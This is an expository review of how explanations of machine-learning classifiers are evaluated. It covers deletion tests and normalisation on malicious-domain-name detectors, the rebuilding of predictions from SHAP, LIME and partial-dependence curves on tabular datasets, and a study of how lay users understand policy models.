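A program can delete a character from a domain name by removing it and closing the gap, which shortens the name, or by putting a padding symbol in its place. Drichel and Meyer tried both on 20 methods. They trained four copies of the network on different parts of their data and averaged the results over names that none of the copies had seen. The table shows six of the methods. Lower is better in every column except sparsity.

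| Method | Characters removed | Characters replaced | Sparsity | Variation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 | 0.259 | 0.751 | 0.182 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.131 | 0.303 | 0.663 | 0.081 |
| B-cos (a modified network) | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.173 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.599 | 0.104 |
| Plain gradient | 0.165 | 0.285 | 0.690 | 0.282 |
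| LRP, alpha-2-beta-1 rule | 0.198 | 0.392 | 0.791 | 0.227 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the characters. Its variants use different rules for dividing. Integrated gradients ranks above the z-plus variant when the program removes characters, but below it when the program replaces them. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, falls from second to twelfth among the 20.

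Both ways of deleting characters produce names unlike any in the training data. Each name is padded on the left, so padding appears before names in training but never in the middle of one. If the network's score drops, the cause may be the missing character or the padding in its place.

Removing a character avoids the strange symbol but also changes the name's length. The Qadars family always generates 12 characters before the dot. When Drichel and Meyer generated Qadars names of other lengths, M-ResNet mostly assigned them to other families. Removing any character from a Qadars name may therefore make the prediction worse, even if an explanation ranked that character last. If the deleted character is the dot, the name is no longer valid. All the malicious names in the training data were valid, while 7.6% of the harmless ones were not, so the prediction may then shift towards "harmless" for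 a reason unrelated to the explanation.

The same problem arises with images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on one image network and found that their ranking changed with the value that replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second feature looks more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first feature looks more important.

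Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image similar to the training data. They propose a replacement computed from the network, which improves the trade-off. This replacement may suit a comparison of methods on one network, but it would edit the inputs differently for two classifiers.

No way of deleting characters is neutral, but researchers can at least report results from several. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of edit for this reason. On the domain-name data, the alpha-2-beta-1 variant of LRP does worse than integrated gradients in both tests, but the tests cannot establish whether integrated gradients is more faithful than the z-plus variant.

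### Sparsity, stability and speed

A heatmap that colours every character is hard to read, even if it is faithful. To assess sparsity, Drichel and Meyer rescaled each explanation's scores to between 0 and 1 and measured how many were close to zero. The alpha-2-beta-1 variant of LRP was the sparsest method, but it sometimes highlighted only characters that counted against the prediction, even when the network was very confident. Drichel and Meyer therefore also multiplied sparsity by one minus the deletion score. Integrated gradients scored best on this combined measure with both deletion methods, though multiplication is only one of many ways to weigh sparsity against the deletion score.

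This measure of sparsity would be unfair for comparing a network with a forest. Five highlighted characters are a third of a 15-character name, while five highlighted features are only 7% of EXPLAIN's 76, yet an analyst has five things to read in both cases. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models with 100 and 500 features in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. Counting the highlighted items would be fairer, provided we don't assume that an item such as "binary matrix rank test" is as easy to read as a letter.

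Stability can mean that a method gives the same explanation each time it runs on one network, or that its explanations agree across copies of the network. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method several times on the same network and compared the features it ranked highest. Integrated gradients and LRP gave identical results each time. For LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, fewer than half of the top features were the same from run to run. Drichel and Meyer tested only methods that always give the same result for the same network, so they measured how much explanations varied between the four copies of M-ResNet. An analyst would notice such variation after a routine update. Low variation does not prove that a method is faithful, because a method that ignored the network and always coloured the same characters would also show no variation.

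Warnecke and colleagues also checked whether each method could explain every input. Methods that rely on random edits often failed because deleting random features from a harmless Android app almost never makes it look malicious. On one of the four networks, over 65% of the apps would have received empty or meaningless explanations.

All the methods that Drichel and Meyer tested were fast enough to use, since even the slowest took about a hundredth of a second per name. Speed can matter in other settings, though, as when LEMNA needed about an hour to explain the largest Android app that Warnecke and colleagues tested.

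### Why a network and a forest cannot share a scale

The deletion score depends on the classifier, even when the explanations are perfect. If researchers also ran the deletion test on EXPLAIN and its explanations scored 0.20, compared with 0.13 for M-ResNet, the difference would not by itself show that the network's explanations are more faithful.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two linear models. Each adds up four weighted yes-or-no features and outputs 1.0 when all four are present. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. In both models, the weights are an exact explanation of the output. Deleting features one by one, largest weight first, lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second, where the weight is more concentrated. A larger drop is supposed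 to mean a more faithful explanation, so the second explanation scores higher even though both are exact.

The way a model combines its inputs also affects the score. Deleting one of two clues changes the output if the model needs both, but not if either is enough. In the examples by Edin and colleagues, the best possible average drop was 0.60 for a model that needed only one of the clues and 0.925 for one that needed both. On short Yelp reviews, it was about 0.3 for one real language network and 0.8 for another, so a drop of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models.

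Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested two feature-based classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, and two neural networks, an LSTM and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT. The tests used words that people had marked as the evidence for a label. When the classifiers saw only those words, RoBERTa kept less of its original confidence than the feature-based classifiers on five of six datasets, which suggests that it relied less on the marked words. But deleting the words also hurt RoBERTa far more, which suggests the opposite. Both results would make sense if RoBERTa's output changes more whenever part of a text is missing.

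Deleting one character from a domain name changes many of EXPLAIN's features, which is a further complication. For example, removing the first letter of mwkwhvkdpp.info leaves wkwhvkdpp.info. The longest run of consonants falls from 10 to 9, the entropy falls from 2.72 to 2.50 bits, the code for the first two characters now stands for "wk", and all three overlapping measures of length change.

Researchers could delete features from EXPLAIN instead, but this would create impossible names, such as one whose length is 10 according to two features and 0 according to another. Deleting ten features would also remove a much smaller share of the input than deleting ten characters, 13% of EXPLAIN's list compared with two thirds of this name.

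### Making the scores comparable

A partial solution is to apply the same edits to the raw names for both classifiers and recompute EXPLAIN's features each time. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) takes this approach with video. It generates a new version of the input instead of retraining the detector, so that one set of edits can be compared across separately trained detectors. For domain names, a program could replace a character with one that other names have in the same position. The name would keep its length, and EXPLAIN would not receive a padding symbol for which it has no features. But this edit is not neutral either, because the new character may count as evidence for another family.

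EXPLAIN ranks features, so the test would also need a way to rank characters for it. The simplest way is to change each character in turn and record the effect on the forest's output. The ranking and the test should use different edits, because otherwise the test would partly measure the explanation method against itself.

Researchers can also score each explanation against random deletion. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, plots the two curves together. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, turn the gap between them into a number:

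$$\text{relative score} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{explanation}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the area under a curve, and the floor is the area if the whole input were missing from the start. Suppose the network's area is 0.60 with random deletion and 0.30 with the explanation, the forest's areas are 0.35 and 0.20, and the floor is 0.05 for both. The forest's explanation has the better raw score, but only because the forest's predictions fail more easily whichever characters are deleted. The relative scores are 0.55 for the network and 0.50 for the forest.

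Random deletion corrects for fragility but not for the number of inputs a model relies on. Deleting features in random order lowers the output of both linear models above by an average of 0.625. The table gives the resulting scores for their exact explanations.

| Score for an exact explanation | Spread weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in output | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Relative to random deletion | 0.33 | 0.73 |
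| Relative to the best and worst orders | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the correction that Edin and colleagues propose. For each model and input, they search for the deletion orders that lower the output fastest and slowest, and place the explanation's score between these limits:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}.$$

The correction rarely changed which explanation method looked best for a given network, but it often changed which network had the more faithful explanations. On one news dataset, the Kendall correlation between the network rankings before and after the correction was only 0.25.

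A 15-character name has about 1.3 trillion possible deletion orders, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. If it keeps five, it needs about 1,100 evaluations per limit for such a name, which is practical for both M-ResNet and EXPLAIN. On the news dataset, however, the search had to keep 1,000 orders before the limits stabilized. The correction also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the "best" order may be the one that produces the strangest names.

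Carton and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation and deals with a classifier's bias towards one class. They divide the drop after deleting the marked words by the drop after deleting the whole text. A drop of 0.3 out of a possible 0.4 counts as 0.75, and a drop of 0.5 out of a possible 0.9 counts as 0.56.

To avoid testing a classifier on unfamiliar inputs, researchers delete the highest-ranked parts from every example, train a new classifier on what remains and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with random deletion. Because the new classifier has been trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps should no longer disrupt its predictions. But it may rely on other evidence. In Madsen and colleagues' example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier can still recognise the opinion without "great". They therefore recompute the explanation after each round of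 deletion, so that "liked" is deleted next.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing 20 methods at ten levels of deletion with four copies of the network would have required Drichel and Meyer to train 800 networks. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation always highlights the ending for one family, a missing ending identifies that family, and the new classifier can learn to look for it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that the recursive version also leaks the label. A more basic objection is that retraining tests a different classifier from the one that made the prediction, so it reveals more about which parts of the data are informative than about M-ResNet or EXPLAIN.

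The 2023 paper instead trains the model from the start on text with missing words, so that deletions resemble its training data and the test can use the model itself. Researchers could train both M-ResNet and EXPLAIN on names with random gaps. They would then have to check again that the two are equally accurate on complete names, and the results would apply only to the versions trained this way.

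The most practical way to compare the two classifiers on domain names seems to be to apply the same edits to both and normalise by the best and worst orders. Names are short enough to search for these orders, and neither step changes the classifiers. Repeating the test with a second kind of edit would show whether the result depends on the kind of edit used.

### Networks built to explain themselves

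B-cos, the twentieth method in Drichel and Meyer's test, is a change to the network itself, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele designed for images. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Its output can be large because the weights are large, even if they match the input poorly. A B-cos unit fixes the overall size of its weights and, when weights and input point in broadly the same direction, outputs

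$$\|x\| \cos^{B}(x, w),$$

where $\|x\|$ is the size of the input and the cosine is 1 if the weights $w$ point in exactly the same direction as the input $x$. With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.5 contributes only a factor of 0.25. The unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data. For any single input, the whole network then amounts to one weighted sum, whose terms serve as the explanation.

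B-cos had the best deletion score of all 20 methods when padding replaced the characters. But this score comes from a different network, so comparing it with the others has the same problem as comparing M-ResNet with EXPLAIN. The B-cos network may simply be more sensitive to padding. Drichel and Meyer found that it was slightly less accurate than M-ResNet and that its explanations did not differ significantly from those of the other methods, so they judged that it was not worth the loss of accuracy.

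Shreekumar and colleagues are more optimistic about their own self-explaining network, XSEC. It learns ten small groups of features for each class and compares each group with a stored pattern. The similarities alone determine the prediction, and the groups that match best form the explanation. They report a minimal loss of performance on five security tasks. On malicious PDF files, XSEC's accuracy was 98.95%, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary network, so it made seven times as many errors. XSEC is only partly a glass box, for the same reason as the image network that Rudin describes. Like Drichel and Meyer, Shreekumar and colleagues compare deletion results across networks without correcting for the differences between them.

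A self-explaining network would still be a useful third arm in a comparison of EXPLAIN and M-ResNet. EXPLAIN has named features but needs a post-hoc explanation, while a B-cos network has a built-in explanation but no named features. If analysts did better with EXPLAIN than with either network, the named features would be the likely reason. If the B-cos network helped them more than M-ResNet did, that would be evidence for building explanations into the network. The two networks' explanations are also easy to compare because both score the same characters.

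### What the explanations revealed

To look for shortcuts, Drichel and Meyer used the five methods that did best on their criteria. They focused on the simpler task of separating harmless names from generated ones, because an attacker gains most from passing as harmless. They used an algorithm to group names with similar heatmaps, then reviewed the groups by hand. When a group suggested a shortcut, they checked it with experiments or against the training data. They found that the network relied on a name's length, number of parts and ending, and on a common prefix. It had probably also learned to recognise invalid names and names specific to the university network that supplied the harmless examples.

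They then retrained the network on data with more and more of these clues removed. The registered part of a name, such as "mwkwhvkdpp", is what remains after removing the ending and any subdomains.

| Data | Accuracy | Generated names detected | Harmless names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
| Valid names, each with a different registered part | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
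| The same, without endings | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| Registered part and ending | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Only part of the fall from 99.9% to 89.1% comes from removing shortcuts. The restricted test sets are also harder, because they leave out invalid names and repeated registrations, which are easy to recognise. Some of the deleted information is genuine evidence. In the family task, the ending can separate Conficker from DNSchanger, and accuracy there fell drastically without it. Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Attackers can choose an ending freely, so it is a poor clue to whether a name is harmless, but it is a good clue to which existing algorithm generated the name.

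A more realistic test used harmless names from a company network, recorded about 17 months after the training data. A network given only the registered part of each name detected 85.7% of generated names on average and flagged 0.5% of harmless ones. Across 311 million harmless names, that false-alarm rate would produce about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the 1.2 million names that all active malware families generated that month. Drichel and Meyer stress that such classifiers were never meant to decide from a single name.

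Named features had not prevented these shortcuts. Drichel and Meyer cite FANCI, the older feature-based classifier, as published work with the same kinds of bias. But named features can make a shortcut easier to recognise, as with the newsgroup classifier. One of the networks that Warnecke and colleagues examined detects malicious PDF files from 135 hand-made features. Its explanations highlighted the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has little to do with security. Another network looks for vulnerabilities in source code by reading the code directly, and its explanations highlighted semicolons and brackets. Warnecke and colleagues suspected that this network had fitted quirks of the training data, but found its explanations difficult for an analyst to use.

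The heatmaps also led to the hyphen repair that greatly improved EXPLAIN's score on Redyms, so they were useful to developers. The repair is weaker evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to M-ResNet, because the hyphen could help EXPLAIN even if M-ResNet recognised Redyms in some other way.

It is not known whether the heatmaps would help the analysts who handle alarms. Drichel and Meyer designed a display that shows them alongside the classifiers' classifications and the computers that looked up each name, but left testing its usefulness to future work. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) asked a university's security team which five features matter most in judging an alert, then checked whether explanations of a neural network ranked the same features highly. Agreement with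 experts measures how plausible an explanation is. If the network relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would fail this check, while an unfaithful one could pass.

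## Thirteen tabular datasets: rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation

A deletion test damages the input to see whether an explanation highlighted the right parts, so the classifier's output may change simply because of the damage. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) instead turns explanations into simple predictors of the model's output and measures how well they do on unseen cases. Someone with an accurate and complete description of how a model uses age, smoking and weight should be able to work out roughly what it will output for a new patient.

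### Adding up the curves

The method needs one curve per feature, showing how the model's output rises or falls with that feature. Two of the four explanation methods in the study produce such curves directly. For partial dependence, a program changes everyone's age to 50, keeps their other features the same and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for other ages. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) describes accumulated local effects (ALE), which use only people who are already close to 50. The program records how much the output changes when their age moves slightly, then adds up these changes across all ages.

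SHAP and LIME score individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer have to turn the scores into curves. For each feature, they sort the cases by the feature's value into 20 groups, average the scores in each group and connect the averages. Because LIME's coefficients are slopes, Selbæk and Hammer first multiply each one by the difference between the case's value and the feature's average value.

To predict the output for a new case $x$, they read each curve at the case's value and add the readings:

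$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Here $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, shifted so that it averages zero, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant that makes the average prediction come out right. The score compares $g$ with the model $f$ on held-out cases:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}{\sum \big(f(x) - \bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. A score of 1 means that the curves reproduce the model exactly. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

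In an invented example, two spam filters use two yes-or-no features, "many links" and "many capitals". The four possible kinds of message are equally common. Filter A starts from 10 points and adds 4 for many links and 2 for many capitals. Filter B does the same but adds 4 more points if a message has both.

| Message has many | Filter A | Rebuilt from curves | Filter B | Rebuilt from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
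| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Capitals | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Links | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 20 | 19 |

Filter A's scores average 15 with many links and 11 without, so its curve for links is +2 or −2 around the overall average of 13. Its curve for capitals is +1 or −1. A message with both gets a rebuilt score of 13 + 2 + 1 = 16, which matches the filter's score exactly, and $R^2$ is 1. Filter B's average is 14, and its curves are ±3 for links and ±2 for capitals. Every rebuilt score is off by one point, because the curves spread the bonus for having both features over messages that have only one. The $R^2$ is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93.

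An interaction can also be completely absent from the curves. If a filter outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise, both curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0. Tan, Caruana and colleagues had already scored explanation curves as predictors in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), and one of their tests showed this problem. When they added the product $x_1x_2$ to a function, the curve for $x_2$ stayed the same because $x_1$ was positive as often as negative. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) addresses this by splitting the data into regions and drawing separate curves for each.

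### Why nothing may be fitted

Selbæk and Hammer give every curve a weight of 1. A flexible learner that learned how best to combine the curves would score higher, but part of that score would be due to the learner. For example, Filter B's curve for links takes the value −3 or +3, depending on whether a message has many links. A decision tree given both curve values and some examples of the filter's output could learn all four scores exactly, and it could do so just as well if the explanation were wrong and the signs of the links curve were swapped.

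Predicting a new case by averaging the total SHAP scores of similar cases has the same kind of problem. The SHAP scores for a case always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so this method only averages the model's outputs for the similar cases, and invented scores with the same totals would work equally well.

On the study's real data, even fitting a single weight for each curve makes a large difference. For the check in the last column, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, so the effects kept their sizes but were matched to the wrong feature values.

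| Source of the curves | $R^2$, weights of 1 | $R^2$, fitted weights | $R^2$, shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |
| No explanation | – | 0.781 | – |

For the row without an explanation, they grouped cases by each feature's value and averaged the model's outputs. This control scores above LIME and below the first three methods, although its deficit to ALE is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They nevertheless present it as losing to every explanation method. Since a predictor with fitted weights can do fairly well without any explanation, only the first column is good evidence about the explanations.

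### How dependent features change the ranking

The 13 real datasets have between 270 and 8,192 rows and cover subjects such as wine quality, diabetes and spam. Selbæk and Hammer added nine synthetic datasets in which they controlled how strongly the features interact and correlate. They trained a random forest, a gradient-boosting model, a neural network and a support vector machine on 20 random splits of each dataset. They count 2,000 evaluations, although four models on 20 splits of 22 datasets would give 1,760.

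With weights of 1, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. It lost to partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer had predicted this, since they prove that if features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. That summary misses interactions, which no sum of one-feature curves can capture.

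The proof fails when features depend on each other. A partial dependence curve for height, for example, may average in the model's prediction for someone who is 1.95 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms, although the training data included nobody like that. ALE avoids such combinations, yet it did not do significantly better than partial dependence on the real data. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE's poor handling of interactions offsets what it gains from handling dependence, but they did not test this.

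These impossible cases can distort a comparison between kinds of model. When the synthetic features had a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence curves reproduced the random forest's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.905 and the neural network's with only 0.541. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, again without testing it directly, that a forest's outputs stay within the range it learned, while a network's can fall far outside it. If so, the same method can look less faithful on a network partly because of the network's outputs for cases that never occur.

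Taking the dependence into account causes a different problem. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider a model that uses one feature and ignores a second feature correlated with it. They calculate the importance of each from the version of SHAP that averages over cases as they really occur. If the correlation is $\rho$ and the model's coefficient is 1, the importances are

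$$1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}\rho^2.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the feature the model uses gets 0.39 and the unused one gets 0.20. Zhu and Apley propose a measure based on ALE that would give the unused feature zero without evaluating the model on impossible cases. Selbæk and Hammer mainly used the version of SHAP that treats the features as independent, and found no difference in $R^2$ when they tried the other version on the tree-based models. But the two versions can rebuild predictions equally well while crediting different features, so equal $R^2$ doesn't show that their explanations agree.

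Selbæk and Hammer also propose using the gain from fitting the weights as a warning sign. Fitting should not help when features are independent, so a clear gain suggests that they are dependent or that the curves have the wrong scale. They estimate that using weights of 1 lowers $R^2$ by only 1–2% for correlations typical of real data, which matches their synthetic data with a correlation of 0.30. On their real data, though, fitting raised the score for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. It also cut SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from the scale of the curves rather than their shape.

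### Quality metrics that reward damage

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the metrics that researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged each explanation by adding random noise to its curves or shuffling their values, and checked whether each metric gave the intact version the better score. Guessing would identify the intact version 50% of the time. In the table, noise of 0.5 has a standard deviation half that of the curve's values.

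| Metric | What it measures | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing random sets of features with their averages changes the output as the scores imply | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | $R^2$ with weights of 1 | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
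| Infidelity | Whether small random changes to the input change the output as the scores imply | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How far the scores concentrate on a few features | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the scores spread over the features | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The damaged explanation usually did better than the intact one on sparseness and complexity. Noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features at random, which makes the explanation look more focused. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 are more concentrated than four scores of 2, whichever set is correct. Infidelity gave the right result under strong noise, but the shuffled curves usually did better on it than the intact ones, apparently because it depends mainly on the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves.

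The test suits the rebuilding method because the damage affects the curves that the method uses directly. But the method's results did not differ significantly from those of faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that it is better. The failures are harder to excuse, since any faithfulness metric should detect that a curve's values are in the wrong places. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluated explanations of models that read documents, also found two faithfulness metrics whose rankings did not correlate with those of the others.

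Drichel and Meyer used sparsity to help choose among heatmaps of domain names. Sparsity is a reasonable measure of how much an analyst has to read, but these results suggest that it is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

### Do the results favour a black box with explanations?

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors on the original task, predicting the true label instead of the model's output. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC, called AUROC in the heart-attack study). AUC needs two classes, so the figures can cover only the eight real datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The other five involve predicting a number, such as the strength of concrete.

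| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four models) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer see this as evidence against Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. The black box is more accurate than the additive model, and the SHAP curves carry nearly as much information about the task as the additive model does. An organisation could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and still give users almost everything the interpretable model would have shown them. They add that the debate also depends on things like a person's ability to contest a decision, which these scores don't measure.

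The figures support a weaker conclusion. The black box is presumably more accurate largely because it uses interactions, which the curves leave out. Its users would get an explanation about as informative as the additive model, but that explanation wouldn't account for the extra accuracy. With the additive model, they would see the exact rule behind each prediction.

An AUC of 0.895 is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. A plain linear model reached 0.883 without explaining the black box, so many different rules can predict these labels fairly well. The $R^2$ of 0.798 is more relevant, though it covers all 13 datasets. It means the SHAP curves fail to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs.

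The additive model could probably have been stronger too, since it had one curve per feature and no terms for pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine in the heart-attack study had both curves and pair terms, and it came within 0.001 of the best black box. Selbæk and Hammer did not define how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal, and an average over eight datasets does not show on how many of them the additive model would have been good enough.

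They also left out the magic_telescope dataset, because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removes the clearest real example of the problem their theory predicts. Tan and colleagues used what appears to be the same dataset. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.941, curves fitted to imitate it reached 0.908, and its partial dependence curves reached 0.828.

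### Why good predictions can come with a bad ranking

The heart-attack study is less encouraging about post-hoc explanations. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked them against a glass-box model's known ranking of its features, KernelSHAP came fairly close (τ = 0.87) but LIME did not (τ = 0.63). Both studies place SHAP above LIME. They seem to disagree about how far such explanations can be trusted, largely because rebuilding predictions and ranking features are different tests.

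Suppose a risk score depends on three features, each with a variance of 1. Waist size has a weight of 3, blood pressure 2 and body weight 1. Waist size and body weight have a correlation of 0.95, and blood pressure is uncorrelated with either. An explanation that swaps the weights of waist size and body weight ranks the three features in reverse order, so τ is −1. But people with larger waists nearly always weigh more, so the swap hardly changes anyone's predicted score. The error has a variance of 0.4 and the score has a variance of 19.7, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.98.

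Conversely, an explanation that doubles every effect in an additive model ranks the features perfectly, but its $R^2$ is 0. LIME has a milder version of this problem because its default settings shrink the coefficients, which is why fitted weights raised its score from 0.540 to 0.762. Kendall's τ also counts a swap between two trivial features as heavily as a swap between the two most important ones, though the first swap hardly affects the predictions.

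Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanation methods on models whose true feature contributions they knew. They ranked the methods once by how well each predicted the model's output and once by how closely its scores matched the true contributions. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of dataset and model. Each ranking contained only four or five methods, so each correlation is rough, but a method that predicted the output well clearly did not always match the true contributions.

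SHAP did much better than LIME in that study too, and matched the true contributions almost exactly on the tabular datasets. On synthetic models, every method got worse as the number of features grew and the features interacted more.

The red-wine dataset, one of the 13, has also been used to test feature rankings. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted each feature of a wine by the same amount and recorded how much the predicted quality changed. The ranking of features by these changes had a correlation of only 0.29 with their ranking by SHAP score, compared with 0.63 on a housing dataset. They attribute the poor result to correlations among the wine's eleven chemical measurements.

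Part of the mismatch may come from the test. In a linear model with independent features, a feature at its average value gets a SHAP score of zero, even if changing it would shift the prediction a lot. Exact Shapley values could therefore also do badly on this test. LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP on both datasets, so SHAP's advantage over LIME does not hold for every kind of test.

Which test matters depends on what the user needs the explanation for. Someone who only needs to anticipate a model's outputs for similar people can use an explanation that mixes up the effects of waist size and body weight. The same explanation would mislead a patient who wants to know which of the two to change, because it understates the effect of waist size by a factor of three. Selbæk and Hammer's results support using post-hoc explanations to anticipate outputs. For deciding what to change, the glass-box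 model has a clear advantage where it is accurate enough, because its curves and grids give both the right predictions and the right effects.

### What the test cannot compare

The method works only for explanations that are functions of named features. A curve for age makes sense because age means the same thing for every patient. The seventh character of a domain name or a pixel in row 40 of a photograph has no fixed meaning, since its effect depends on what surrounds it. M-ResNet's heatmaps would first have to be translated into shared units, with the losses described for review texts. EXPLAIN's 76 features have names, but computing partial dependence for them would create impossible domain names, as deleting them does.

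Even when both models use the same named features, their scores are not directly comparable. If a neural network relies more on interactions than a forest does, even accurate curves will reproduce the network's predictions less well than the forest's. Researchers could compare each explanation with the best possible additive summary of its model, which partial dependence provides when the features are independent. Partial dependence is no longer an upper limit when features depend on each other, and on the real data 48% of the results for the other methods exceeded its score.

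Converting an explanation to curves can also lose information. On a loan dataset, Tan and colleagues found that individual SHAP values predicted the outcome with a typical error of 1.99, compared with 5.10 after averaging the values into curves. *midr* (2025) notes that a smooth curve can be hard to estimate from SHAP values when data are limited. Selbæk and Hammer used 20 groups per feature throughout and did not check whether a different number would change the results.

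They describe their method as an automated counterpart of simulatability, with a formula in place of the person who predicts the model's output. The formula adds up every curve exactly, including all 57 for the spam dataset. No reader could do that by eye, so a high score does not show that people would understand the explanation.

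## Public-policy predictions: measuring what lay people understand

To find out whether people understand a classifier, researchers have to test them. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people who work in schools and real estate, aiming to quantify the disputed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Each participant saw a glass-box model and a black box, answered questions about both and rated how well they understood them.

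### Two policy problems and four displays

The education task was to predict whether a Portuguese secondary-school student would fail the final year, so that the school could offer tutoring. The data had 1,044 records and 33 features, such as the first-year grade. The housing task was to predict whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which houses to inspect. The housing data had 21,613 records and 20 features.

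Bell and colleagues assumed that the authorities could act on only a quarter of cases, so besides accuracy they measured precision in the top quarter, the share of the 25% highest-scoring cases that actually belong to the class.

| Model | Shown to participants | Education: accuracy | Education: top-quarter precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: top-quarter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
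| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

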